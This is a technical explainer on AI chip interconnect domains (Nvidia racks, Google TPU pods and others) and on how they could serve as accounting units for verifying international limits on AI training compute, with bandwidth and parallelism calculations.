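# Rack-scale systems and TPU pods as units for counting AI compute

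## What is a fast-interconnect domain, and why count AI compute by it?

A fast-interconnect domain is a set of AI chips that share links roughly ten times faster, per chip, than a data center's ordinary network. AI chips are processors built for the calculations behind AI models, and the best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Engineers usually call such a set a scale-up domain. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (Devraj, Bowen and Singh, 2026) describes it as a group of GPUs inside one physical enclosure, which is a server in older designs and a full rack in the newest. Google's equivalent, the TPU pod, spreads over many racks, so a domain needs the fast links but not a single enclosure.

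Fast-interconnect domains matter for AI policy because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. A law or treaty that limits such training has to count chips, and a useful count depends on which chips are grouped together.

### How chips share a training run

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. According to Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter*, the model processes text in small units called tokens and predicts the next one, the software checks the prediction against the right answer, and the parameters shift slightly to improve the model's predictions. This cycle repeats trillions of times.

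One chip cannot train a large model, partly because it would take too long. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the original Transformer, the 2017 ancestor of today's language models, needed 8 GPUs for 12 hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed around 16,000 GPUs for around two months. One chip also has too little memory. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, and each GPU in a current Nvidia rack holds a little under 0.3 terabytes.

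So developers divide the run among chips. They can give each chip a copy of the model and different text to work on, in which case the chips must regularly combine the adjustments they compute to keep the copies the same. They can also split the model across chips, in which case each chip needs results from others before it can finish its part of the calculation. Large runs use both methods. In either case, the chips repeatedly compute for a moment and then exchange data.

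Many of these exchanges are collective: every chip in a group contributes data, and none can finish until the last contribution arrives. A simple model, which Devraj and colleagues take as their starting point, gives the time to send one message as

T = α + S / B

where α is a fixed startup delay, S the number of bytes and B the bandwidth, meaning the data the link moves per second. When S is large, bandwidth dominates. If the exchange takes longer than the software can hide behind useful calculation, expensive chips sit idle, and utilization (the share of a chip's peak speed that the run uses) falls.

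The formula leaves out the time chips spend waiting for one another. Devraj and colleagues traced about 300,000 exchanges during the training of four language models and found that identical GPUs doing identical work reached the same exchange hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart. In an 8-GPU domain, this waiting took up nearly 40 percent of the communication time for one common way of splitting up a model. More bandwidth does not shorten it. Even the fastest links do not make a rack of 72 GPUs behave quite like one giant processor. Nvidia and Microsoft both describe the rack that way, which is fair as a description of how programmers use it.

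### From the chip to linked sites

The hardware is organized in nested levels. Several chips sit in a server, along with ordinary processors, memory and storage. Servers slide into a rack, a tall cabinet with shared power and cooling. Racks make up a pod, pods fill a building, and neighboring buildings form a campus. Long-distance fiber links campuses.

Microsoft's Fairwater sites show the whole sequence, from a single rack to linked sites. Each rack holds up to 72 Nvidia GPUs and draws about 140 kilowatts, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025). The Wisconsin campus has three buildings on 315 acres, and a dedicated fiber network connects it to a sister site near Atlanta. Distance matters even within a building, so Microsoft stacked the racks on two floors to shorten the cables between them.

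Microsoft and Google use the word "pod" differently. Microsoft uses it for a group of racks on the data-center network, so one Microsoft pod contains many fast-interconnect domains. A full Google pod is a single domain, with up to 9,600 chips for the current training TPU, according to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). A fast-interconnect domain therefore doesn't always correspond to the same level of hardware. It has been a server, is now often a rack, and at Google can be several rows of racks.

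### Three kinds of link, and how to read their speeds

Chips inside a domain communicate over dedicated links. Nvidia's is called NVLink, and Nvidia's manual for its rack systems, *Networking*, gives its bandwidth as 1.8 terabytes per second (TB/s) per GPU. The scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet, connects domains to each other. Nvidia lists 800 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) per GPU for this network in its GB300 NVL72 rack. Inter-site links, which are bundles of optical fiber, connect separate sites. A description of Microsoft's long-distance AI network, quoted in *multicluster training*, puts its capacity at up to 400 terabits per second.

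These published figures are not directly comparable. Network engineers measure bandwidth in bits and chip designers mostly in bytes. There are 8 bits in a byte, so 800 Gbit/s is 100 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Nvidia's 1.8 TB/s also adds up both directions, 900 GB/s each way at the same time, while the network figure counts only one. In each direction, a GPU in this rack therefore has nine times as much bandwidth inside the domain as outside it. Comparing 1.8 TB/s with 100 GB/s gives a mistaken ratio of eighteen, and failing to convert the bits as well gives about two.

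| Link | Published figure | One-way bandwidth per chip | Time to send 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain (NVLink) | 1.8 TB/s per GPU, both directions | 900 GB/s | about 1 millisecond |
| Scale-out network | 800 Gbit/s per GPU | 100 GB/s | 10 milliseconds |
| Inter-site link | 400 Tbit/s for the whole network | 0.5 GB/s, if 100,000 chips share it equally | 2 seconds |

The last row depends on an assumption about sharing and treats the 400 terabits as a one-way total, so it shows only the order of magnitude. The times also ignore the startup delay, which grows with distance. Light in fiber takes about 5 milliseconds to travel the roughly 1,000 kilometers between Wisconsin and Atlanta. But a low-bandwidth link slows a run only slightly if little data has to cross it, so developers arrange their runs to limit that traffic. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs*, a guide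 to Google's hardware, advises programmers to limit how long a computation waits for data from the network between pods.

The companies' own material contains mistakes over units. Microsoft's posts give 1.8 TB/s as the figure for the rack, but it is the figure for one GPU. The whole rack has 72 times as much, which is the 130 TB/s on Nvidia's product page. The 900 GB/s figure is also ambiguous, because it is the one-way bandwidth of a Blackwell GPU, the generation in these racks, and the two-way bandwidth of the older H100. The ratio is not always nine to one, either. For Google's TPU 8t, ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* lists 19.2 Tbit/s per chip inside the pod and 400 Gbit/s outside. That is a ratio of 48 to 1, or 24 to 1 if the larger number counts both directions. A rule that defined a domain by an exact speed ratio would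 have to settle these questions first.

Most data centers also have a front-side network, which connects the chips to storage and to everything else in the building. It can also connect them to other sites. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026) write in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* that very large training runs use Google's front-side network to span several locations. An inspector looking for inter-site links therefore could not assume that they are separate, labeled equipment.

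### Why an agreement would need an accounting unit

If several governments agreed to ban training runs above a certain size, or to let inspectors monitor them, they would probably begin with what *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calls a compute threshold, the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. The threshold can be a total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) or a speed (FLOP per second). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two jobs for inspectors looking for undeclared computing. They must check that the use of every known data center is accounted for, and that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips.

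*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, a method of checking known data centers by comparing two totals. Inspectors verify what the operator says the chips did and add it up. They then calculate what the same chips could have done in the same period. If the difference is too small for a forbidden run, the operator has shown compliance. The totals are never exact. For example, chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so an operator might report a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

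Every such comparison needs a boundary that determines which chips are included. The chips inside it form the accounting unit, which an operator declares and an inspector counts and checks as a single entry. The unit's size can change the result. For example, suppose an agreement bans runs above 10^25 FLOP, and each of ten halls has 2 × 10^24 FLOP that the operator cannot explain. Every hall passes if counted separately. But if the links between the halls let them work on one model together, the unexplained computing adds up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the limit. If the links don't allow this, no hall has enough unexplained computing for a banned run.

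*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, counts compute by the "covered chip cluster", which is any set or networked cluster of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or memory. (One H100-equivalent of computing is the speed of one Nvidia H100, about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second.) This definition depends heavily on what "networked" means, since nearly every computer has a network connection of some speed.

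Nuclear inspectors have long used a unit of this kind, the material balance area. The 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it as an area, in or outside a facility, where inspectors can determine how much nuclear material enters or leaves in each transfer and, when necessary, how much is physically there. The operator keeps a running record of the contents and periodically takes a physical inventory. The difference between the two is called "material unaccounted for", and the agency tests whether measurement error can explain it. The area's size should be chosen to reflect how accurately inspectors can draw up the balance, and its boundary should be placed to take advantage of seals and cameras. The agency may merge several areas into one, and a state may ask for a special area around a commercially sensitive process.

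*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats chip registries as the counterpart of nuclear material accountancy, but warns that chips, unlike uranium or plutonium, emit no radiation for border detectors to pick up. Counting chips should still be easier than weighing powder in a processing plant, because chips are separate items that can carry serial numbers. The larger difference is that an inventory alone doesn't show how many training systems the chips form. Ten kilograms of plutonium split between two stores is still ten kilograms, but ten thousand chips split between two buildings may amount to one training system or two smaller ones.

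### Three tests for a good unit

An agreement on large training runs needs to measure combinable capacity, which is the total speed of all the chips that can work on one run at acceptable utilization. The question is whether counting the chips in a fast-interconnect domain measures this capacity better than counting the chips in a building.

The initial case for counting by domain is that the manufacturer builds its fast links into the hardware, the chips inside can work together, and bandwidth drops by a factor of nine or more at its edge. A building's walls cause no such drop, but a building is easy to find on a map, and operators increasingly design buildings as single machines. Microsoft, for example, runs each Fairwater data center as one cluster on a single network. Other evidence suggests that both units may be too small. Google's engineers report software that can join more than a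 million TPUs in one training cluster, and Epoch AI judges a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites technically feasible in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*

One test of a unit for counting compute is whether it contains all the chips that can train a model together. A unit that is too small fails this test because it splits the chips for one possible training run across several entries, each of which looks harmless on its own.

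Exclusion requires the unit to leave out chips that cannot join the run. If two companies rent halves of the same building and their clusters are not linked, counting the building as one unit would give a capacity that neither company has. A useful unit must satisfy both inclusion and exclusion, because a whole country would nearly always satisfy the first and a single chip always satisfies the second.

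The remaining test is identifiability, which means an inspector must be able to find the boundary, confirm what is inside it, and check later that it has not moved. Racks and cables are at least visible, but a boundary that exists only in a network switch's settings could pass the inclusion and exclusion tests during an inspection and be removed later that day.

Inclusion and exclusion both depend on whether chips can train together, which is a matter of degree. Two data halls joined by a slow link might train one model at 40 percent utilization with one method and at 5 percent with another. A developer who is in a hurry or evading a treaty may accept lower utilization than a commercial operator would. Anyone judging a proposed unit therefore has to state how much lost utilization they consider acceptable.

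## Which fast-interconnect domains exist, and how big are they?

Nvidia's largest domain on the market in late 2026 joins 72 chips, while Google's newest training pod joins up to 9,600. Most of the difference comes from wiring, because Nvidia connects its chips through switches, Google connects each chip to its neighbors, and the two methods have different limits.

### Switches and neighbors

The simplest way to connect a few chips is to run links directly between every pair. Alps, a Swiss supercomputer, does this in groups of four Nvidia GPUs. According to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026), six links join each pair and together provide 150 GB/s in each direction. Each GPU therefore divides 18 links among three partners, and it can use only six of them when it has data for just one partner.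 Direct wiring also doesn't work for much larger groups, because a GPU with 18 links cannot connect directly to the 71 others in a group of 72.

In a switched domain, all of each GPU's links go to switch chips, which Nvidia calls NVSwitches, and these forward data to the destination GPU. A GPU can send at full speed to one other GPU or divide the same bandwidth among many, and every pair is equally far apart in the network. In the DGX A100, an 8-GPU server from 2020, each GPU has twelve links to six switch chips and can send 300 GB/s to any of the other seven GPUs.

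The number of ports on a switch chip limits the size of such a domain. A switch can deliver data only to the GPUs plugged into it, so for every GPU to use all its links to reach any other, every switch needs a port for every GPU. In *Nvidia*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) apply this limit to a planned Nvidia rack whose switches have 144 ports, so the rack can hold at most 144 GPUs. A 288-GPU version that suppliers have explored would need switches with more ports, or would have less bandwidth between its two racks than within them.

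Adding a second layer of switches raises the maximum to r²/2 GPUs, where r is the number of ports per switch, or 10,368 GPUs with 144-port switches. Half the ports on each first-layer switch connect to GPUs and the other half connect to the second layer. But this requires three times as many switch chips per GPU, and some links become too long for copper and need more expensive optical connections. Patel and colleagues write that a 576-GPU domain for Nvidia's earlier Blackwell generation was uneconomic largely because of the optical parts.

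Google's training pods use a three-dimensional torus, in which each chip links to six neighbors, two along each dimension. Chips at one edge of the grid link to chips at the opposite edge, so every row forms a ring. Adding chips to a pod makes the rings longer, but each chip still needs only six links.

The disadvantage is distance. Data for a faraway chip passes through the chips in between, and engineers call each step a hop. The longest trip goes halfway around a ring in each dimension:

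maximum hops = X/2 + Y/2 + Z/2

Gupta and Mugazambi calculate that in a group of 1,024 chips arranged 8 × 8 × 16, the most distant chips are 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops apart. In a full pod of 9,600 chips, they would be 32 hops apart if the chips were arranged 20 × 20 × 24, one shape that would fit.

Distance costs bandwidth too. Suppose each chip in that 20 × 20 × 24 pod divides its bandwidth b equally among its six links, and all 4,800 chips in one half send data to the other half at once. The boundary between the halves cuts 400 rings in two places each, so 800 links have to carry everything, and each chip gets

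800 × (b/6) / 4,800 = b/36

Google's figure of 19.2 Tbit/s per chip means 1.2 TB/s one way if it counts both directions, or 2.4 TB/s if it counts only one, so each chip gets about 33 or 67 GB/s across the middle of the pod. That is similar to the 50 GB/s the chip gets from the scale-out network. To avoid this limit, programmers arrange a run so that most data goes between neighboring chips, where the links work at full speed. Chip placement matters less in an Nvidia rack.

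Google replaced the torus with a layout called Boardfly in TPU 8i, the sister chip it designed mainly for running trained models. Gupta and Mugazambi attribute the change to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of their specialized parts, which may sit on any chip. In Boardfly, four chips form a ring on a board, copper cables connect eight boards into a group, and optical links connect up to 36 groups. Any chip can reach any other within seven hops, against 16 for a torus of 1,024 chips. The 36 groups contain 1,152 chips, but Google lists only 1,024 as active. The rest are presumably spares, so either number can be a correct count of the chips in a domain.

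### Inside a GB300 NVL72

The GB300 NVL72 is a single liquid-cooled rack. Raffi and colleagues describe 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs, for a total of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nine more trays hold two switch chips each.

Each of the rack's 72 GPUs has 18 NVLink ports, one for each of the 18 switch chips, which makes 1,296 links in total. Each link carries 100 GB/s, counting both directions, so each GPU has 1.8 TB/s of bandwidth and the rack has 130 TB/s. If one switch chip failed, each GPU would in principle lose an eighteenth of its bandwidth but could still reach every other GPU.

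The rack's computing speed is harder to determine. Raffi and colleagues list 360 petaflops (360 × 10^15 operations per second) at 16-bit precision, or 5 petaflops per GPU. But Nvidia lists 160 exaflops for 40,000 of its newer Rubin GPUs, which is only 4 petaflops each. The 5-petaflop figure probably counts sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the nominal speed by skipping multiplications when half the numbers are zero. Training seldom uses sparsity, and the usual figure for an H100 leaves it out. Without it, a GB300 rack delivers about 180 petaflops, or roughly 180 H100-equivalents. If a declaration form didn't mention sparsity, the declared speed could be off by a factor of two.

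The next rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, keeps the same number of GPUs and doubles their bandwidth. Nvidia gives 3.6 TB/s per GPU and 260 TB/s for the rack, counting both directions, with four switch chips in each switch tray and a "spine" of 5,000 cables. When the 72 GPUs need the sum of their results, the switches can add the numbers in transit so that each GPU doesn't have to collect and add them itself. Technicians can replace a switch tray while the rack runs. The rack also works with some of its trays missing, so 72 is the maximum number of GPUs, and an inspector could find a working domain with fewer.

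### Inside a TPU 8t superpod

A TPU 8t superpod has 9,600 chips, two petabytes of memory and a speed of 121 exaflops, according to *Our eighth generation TPUs* by Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure. The totals match the per-chip figures: 9,600 × 216 gigabytes is 2.07 petabytes, and 9,600 × 12.6 petaflops is 121 exaflops. Each chip has its own 216 gigabytes and reaches the rest over the links between chips, though Google describes the memory as shared.

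The superpod's 121 exaflops are at 4-bit precision. Chips can represent a number with 16, 8 or 4 bits, and using fewer bits makes them faster but less accurate. H100-equivalents are based on 16-bit speed. If a chip's speed halves each time the number of bits doubles, the superpod does about 30 exaflops at 16 bits, or 30,500 H100-equivalents. Dividing 121 exaflops by the H100's 990 teraflops gives a misleading 122,000, because it compares 4-bit speed with 16-bit speed.

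That rule doesn't always hold. Nvidia lists its 40,000 Rubin GPUs at 1,400 exaflops for training at 4 bits, 700 at 8 bits and only 160 at 16 bits. If a superpod's speed fell as steeply, it would have about 14,000 H100-equivalents. Earlier TPUs ran 8-bit arithmetic at twice their 16-bit speed, which makes the higher estimate more likely, but a treaty body would want the 16-bit figure from Google.

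Precision also complicates comparisons between generations. Vahdat writes that the new pod has nearly three times the computing performance of the previous one, Ironwood. That matches the ratio of the new pod's 121 exaflops to the 42.5 exaflops Google gave for an Ironwood pod, but the Ironwood figure is for 8-bit numbers and the new one is for a lower precision. With 8-bit numbers for both, the gain is closer to 1.4 times.

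### How mirrors divide a pod

Few customers need 9,600 chips at once, so Google divides its pods into smaller toruses called slices. It published the method in 2023 for TPU v4, an earlier generation with 4,096 chips per pod.

Each TPU v4 rack holds a block of 64 chips, arranged 4 × 4 × 4 and joined by copper. Sixteen optical links leave each of the block's six faces, for a total of 96. They run to optical circuit switches, which use movable mirrors to reflect light from one fiber into another. An optical circuit switch holds a path open between two fibers until software tilts the mirrors again, whereas an NVSwitch directs each piece of data separately.

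If a customer wants 512 chips, the software picks eight free blocks from anywhere in the pod and sets the mirrors to connect their faces in a 2 × 2 × 2 arrangement. The outer faces connect back to each other to complete an 8 × 8 × 8 torus. Other customers use the remaining blocks. While the mirrors stay in place, chips in different slices can exchange data only over the scale-out network. When the customer leaves, the software can return the eight blocks to a larger slice without anyone moving a cable.

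If a rack fails, the software can use the same mirrors to connect a healthy one in its place. Vahdat says optical switching reconfigures the hardware around failures without human help, and lists it among the features that should let TPU 8t spend over 97 percent of its time on useful work. The new pod's 9,600 chips would divide evenly into 150 blocks of 64, although Google may have changed the block size.

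A pod's current size is the number of chips its mirrors connect now, and its potential size is the number they could connect. A rule about combinable capacity should use the potential size, because a record of current slices could be out of date soon after an inspection.

### Domains in late 2026

Other manufacturers use both designs. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its Ascend processors all-to-all, as Devraj and colleagues note. The system spans 16 racks joined by optical links, which use more power and more parts than copper. In September 2025 Huawei announced two larger successors, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD with 8,192 chips for late 2026 and the Atlas 960 with 15,488 for late 2027. Amazon's Trainium2 UltraServer links 64 chips in a torus-like layout, while the 144-chip Trainium3 version uses switches. AMD's Helios rack has 72 GPUs, the same number as Nvidia's.

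The table gives H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision without sparsity. An asterisk marks a figure estimated from a published 4-bit or 8-bit speed with the halving rule. A dash means the maker has not settled or published the figure.

| Domain | Status | Chips | Racks | One-way bandwidth per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia DGX A100 server | Older, in use | 8 | Part of one | 300 GB/s | 2.5 |
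| Nvidia 8-GPU H100 server | In use | 8 | Part of one | 450 GB/s | 8 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | Shipping | 72 | 1 | 900 GB/s | about 180 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | Shipping | 72 | 1 | 1,800 GB/s | about 290 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra NVL144 | Announced, reportedly delayed to 2028 | 144 | 1 | 1,800 GB/s | – |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra NVL576 | Announced, probably in low volume | 576 | 8 | – | – |
| Nvidia Feynman NVL1152 | Announced | 1,152 | 8 | – | – |
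| Google TPU 8t superpod | Announced April 2026 for release that year | 9,600 | about 150, at 64 chips each | 1,200 or 2,400 GB/s | about 30,500* |
| Google TPU 8i pod | Announced April 2026 for release that year | 1,152 | – | 1,200 or 2,400 GB/s | about 2,900* |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Shipping | 384 | 16 | about 390 GB/s | about 300 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Announced for late 2026 | 8,192 | 160 | 1,000 or 2,000 GB/s | about 4,000* |
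| Amazon Trn2 UltraServer | Shipping | 64 | 2 | about 640 GB/s | about 43 |
| Amazon Trn3 UltraServer | Shipping | 144 | 2 | about 1,200 GB/s | about 100 |
| AMD Helios | Announced for 2026 | 72 | 1 | 1,800 GB/s | about 700* |

The number of chips in a domain is a poor guide to its computing power. Huawei's 384 chips in 16 racks are together about as fast as 72 Rubin GPUs in one rack. Amazon's 144-chip UltraServer has twice as many chips as a GB300 rack but a little over half the speed. The estimate for AMD is uncertain because it relies on the halving rule, which fails for Nvidia's Rubin.

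For the largest domains, the building starts to look like a natural unit again. A TPU 8t superpod would fill about 150 racks, and an Atlas 950 fills 160 cabinets. At the other extreme, several H100 servers fit in one rack with no fast links between them.

### What the number in a name counts

Nvidia includes the number of GPUs in each rack's name, but it has changed its definition of a GPU. Each GPU in its current racks is a package of two dies, which are separate pieces of silicon that work together. In 2025 Nvidia planned to count dies instead of packages, starting with the Rubin generation. SemiAnalysis pointed out at the time that the first Rubin rack would therefore be called NVL144, even though it had 72 packages and much the same architecture as its predecessor, the NVL72.

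Nvidia later went back to counting packages, as CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports. An editor's note on Nvidia's blog describes the switch from Vera Rubin NVL144 to Vera Rubin NVL72 as a "branding change", so the two names refer to the same rack.

Nvidia has since given the old names to different machines. It first planned Rubin Ultra, the generation after Rubin, as a rack with 144 packages of four dies each, using a new rack design called Kyber. heise online's *Kyber Rack* explains that Nvidia called this rack NVL576 because it has 576 dies (144 × 4). By March 2026, Nvidia was calling the Kyber rack NVL144 and using NVL576 for eight joined racks of its current design, Oberon.

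| Name | Meaning in 2025 | Meaning in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVL144 | One Vera Rubin rack with 72 packages, or 144 dies | One Kyber rack with 144 packages |
| NVL576 | One Kyber rack with 144 packages, or 576 dies | Eight Oberon racks with 576 packages in all |

So an inventory entry for "one NVL144" could refer to either of two racks, one with twice as many packages as the other. Nvidia's corrected blog post uses the new package count for Vera Rubin but still uses the old die count for Kyber, which it describes as connecting 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs.

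The amount of computing power a product name stands for can change even if the definition of a GPU stays fixed. In mid-2026 Nvidia replaced the four-die Rubin Ultra with a two-die version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026). That halved the speed of each package but left the planned rack's package count at 144. Counting in H100-equivalents avoids this problem, as long as everyone uses the same precision and treats sparsity the same way.

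### From 8 chips to 72, and perhaps 1,152

For years, the standard Nvidia domain was an 8-GPU server. It grew to 72 GPUs with the Blackwell generation, and the chips also got faster. A DGX A100 server has about 2.5 H100-equivalents and a Vera Rubin rack about 290, so the compute in Nvidia's largest standard domain grew more than a hundredfold in six years, while the number of GPUs grew ninefold. An agreement that limited each operator to ten domains would therefore have allowed far more compute at the end of that period than at the start.

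CRN Asia reports that Nvidia also still offers a small domain, the HGX Rubin NVL8 platform, which has eight Rubin GPUs. Two buyers of the same chip can therefore have domains that differ ninefold in size. At 4 petaflops per GPU, the eight GPUs add up to about 32 H100-equivalents, so one server would be at twice the 16-equivalent threshold in the draft superintelligence treaty.

Nvidia announced with its quarterly results on November 17, 2026 that its Vera Rubin rack had shipped. Two weeks later, a company vice president said Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 of the racks a month, according to a Korean news site (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). That is more than 72,000 GPUs a month, or about 290,000 H100-equivalents.

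Nvidia plans to connect 1,152 GPUs across eight Kyber racks in the Feynman generation, which follows Rubin Ultra. Copper is the main obstacle to domains this large. It is cheap and reliable, but a fast signal fades within a few meters, and designers can fit only about 144 GPUs within that distance. Larger domains need optical links between racks. Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to build NVL576 mostly for testing and to use optical links in high volume only in the 1,152-GPU system, which they described as years away and likely to change.

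Wiring the 144-GPU rack with cables would take more than 20,000 of them, so Nvidia chose a rigid circuit board instead. Trade analyses cited by Tom's Hardware describe a board with 78 layers and an area of nearly a square meter. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that problems making the board had delayed the rack by more than a year, to 2028. It also reported that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap, two 72-GPU racks placed back to back, after its largest customers objected to running two linked cabinets as one unit. If both reports are right, the largest Rubin Ultra domain in 2027 will have 72 GPUs. Nvidia replied only that its roadmap was intact, and its finance chief said in November that it was on track, but neither statement makes clear whether the original roadmap still stands.

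Larger domains may also bring diminishing returns. Devraj and colleagues measured how long GPUs wait for one another and built a model to extend those measurements to larger domains. In the model, the average wait grows at least logarithmically with the number of GPUs, because a bigger group is more likely to contain a slow one at any given moment. In their simulations, going from 72 to 144 GPUs added enough communication time to cancel the savings from doubling each GPU's bandwidth from 3.6 to 7.2 TB/s. When they included waiting in calculating the best way to divide a switch's capacity, the optimal number of GPUs fell by up to 42 percent, with each getting 1.7 times the bandwidth.

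These are simulations based on much smaller systems and cover a few ways of dividing up a model. Nvidia also has reasons to build large domains that have little to do with training, such as serving mixture-of-experts models to many users at once. Still, a treaty drafter should not assume that domains will keep growing. Nvidia's could reach 1,152 chips by the end of the decade or stay at 72 for several more years, and a definition based on either number would soon need revision.

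## Why does some training traffic have to stay inside the domain?

To keep chips busy, training traffic has to stay inside a fast-interconnect domain when the chips exchange a lot of data for each calculation and can't continue until it arrives. The data could cross the slower scale-out network, but the chips would then sit idle longer, in some cases longer than they spend calculating. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on how the developer divides the run.

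### Four ways to divide a training run

A language model is a stack of layers, often around 100. Each layer receives a list of numbers for every token, combines it with the layer's parameters and passes on a new list of the same length. That length, h, is the layer's width. In each training step, the software runs a batch of text forward through the layers, works backward through them to calculate how each parameter should change, and then updates the parameters. Chips usually process the batch in smaller portions called microbatches.

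Tensor parallelism divides the calculation within each layer. Most of a layer's parameters are in large tables called matrices, and in a group of eight chips, each chip holds an eighth of every matrix. Each chip can therefore compute only a partial result for each token, and the group has to add up its eight partial results before any chip can continue. In the usual scheme, this happens twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, or 400 times per microbatch in a 100-layer model. Devraj and colleagues note that these exchanges are large and usually don't overlap with calculation, so developers often keep tensor groups inside a domain.

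Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of a layer's specialized parts, called experts. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 512 experts per layer and uses 22 for each token, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The experts are on different chips, so every chip sends its tokens to the chips with the chosen experts, then collects the results. The backward pass repeats both transfers in reverse.

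With pipeline parallelism, developers divide a model's layers, in order, among groups of chips called stages. When a stage finishes a microbatch, it sends its output to the next stage. The next stage can't start on that microbatch until the output arrives, but it can work on another one in the meantime.

With data parallelism, groups of chips train copies of the model on different text and exchange gradients, the adjustments each copy has calculated for the parameters. The copies need the combined gradients before they can update the parameters, but the exchange can start while the backward pass is still running.

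The table draws partly on *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026), which describes the Allen Institute for AI's software for training mixture-of-experts models.

| Parallelism | What each chip holds | What chips send | How often | Do chips wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | A slice of every matrix | Partial results for every token | Four times per layer and microbatch | Yes, nearly always |
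| Expert | Some of each layer's experts | Tokens and the experts' results | Four times per expert layer and microbatch | Mostly |
| Pipeline | A few consecutive layers | Each token's numbers, at stage boundaries only | Once forward and once backward per microbatch | Only without another microbatch to work on |
| Data | A model copy, or part of one | Gradients | Usually once per step | Only at the end of the step |

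Large runs combine these methods. Nvidia trained an earlier model on 768 servers with eight H100 GPUs each, according to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). The run used 8-way tensor parallelism and 12 pipeline stages, so each copy of the model took up 96 GPUs. Each tensor-parallel group was the size of one server, which was then Nvidia's standard domain.

### How tensor parallelism fills the fast links

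Comparing the time chips spend sending data with the time they spend calculating, for one token in one layer, shows why tensor parallelism needs fast links.

A standard layer has about 12h² parameters, of which 4h² are in the attention part, where tokens exchange information, and 8h² in the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Each parameter requires two operations per token going forward, a multiplication and an addition, and four going backward. The layer therefore needs 6 × 12h² = 72h² operations per token. If N chips share the work and each performs F operations per second, then

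compute time = 72h² / (N × F)

For the communication time, each of the four sums involves h numbers of two bytes, or 2h bytes per token. In the common ring method, chips pass partial sums around a circle and then pass the totals around again. Each chip sends 2(N − 1)/N copies of the data, which is close to two. The four sums therefore require each chip to send about 4 × 2 × 2h = 16h bytes per token. At a one-way bandwidth of B bytes per second,

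communication time = 16h / B

Dividing the second time by the first gives

communication / compute ≈ (2/9) × N × F / (h × B)

Processing more tokens at once doesn't improve the ratio of calculation to traffic, because both grow in proportion to the number of tokens. Adding chips makes the ratio worse, because each chip has less to calculate but still sends about as much data. Wider layers improve it, because calculation grows with the square of the layer width, h², while traffic grows only with h.

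Suppose each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of an H100, and the layer is 16,384 wide. The table uses the two bandwidths of a GB300 rack, 900 GB/s inside the domain and 100 GB/s outside. Its last column assumes that chips never calculate and communicate at the same time.

| Chips in the tensor group | One-way bandwidth per chip | Communication / compute | Share of time spent calculating |
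|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 900 GB/s | 0.12 | 89% |
| 8 | 100 GB/s | 1.1 | 48% |
| 72 | 900 GB/s | 1.1 | 48% |
| 72 | 100 GB/s | 9.8 | 9% |

Moving an eight-chip tensor group onto the scale-out network nearly halves its speed. Expanding the group to all 72 chips in a rack slows it just as much, because using nine times as many chips has the same effect as cutting the bandwidth to a ninth. The traffic that most needs fast links therefore comes from groups much smaller than the largest domains. A tensor group of eight would work about as well in an eight-chip server as in a rack if the links were equally fast.

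The ratio in the example is too low for current hardware. A GB300 GPU is about 2.5 times as fast as the chip in the example, which raises the ratio for eight chips to about 0.3 inside the domain and 2.7 outside. Other simplifications make the ratio too high. Chips rarely reach their peak speed, and the formula leaves out the part of the attention calculation that grows with the length of the text. If the switches add up the partial results in transit, as Nvidia's can, each chip needs to send only about half as much.

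Some developers avoid this traffic by not using tensor parallelism. But a wide layer and its intermediate results may not fit into one chip's memory, and the other methods can use only a limited number of chips. For example, a 100-layer model has at most 100 pipeline stages, and a batch contains only so much text to divide among copies of the model.

### Traffic that can leave the domain

The same kind of calculation gives a very different answer for data parallelism. Suppose M chips hold one copy of a model with P parameters and process T tokens in each step. Each chip has P/M gradients of two bytes and sends about two copies of them, or 4P/M bytes. It also performs 6PT/M operations. If b is its bandwidth outside the domain,

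communication / compute ≈ [4P / (M × b)] / [6PT / (M × F)] = (2/3) × F / (T × b)

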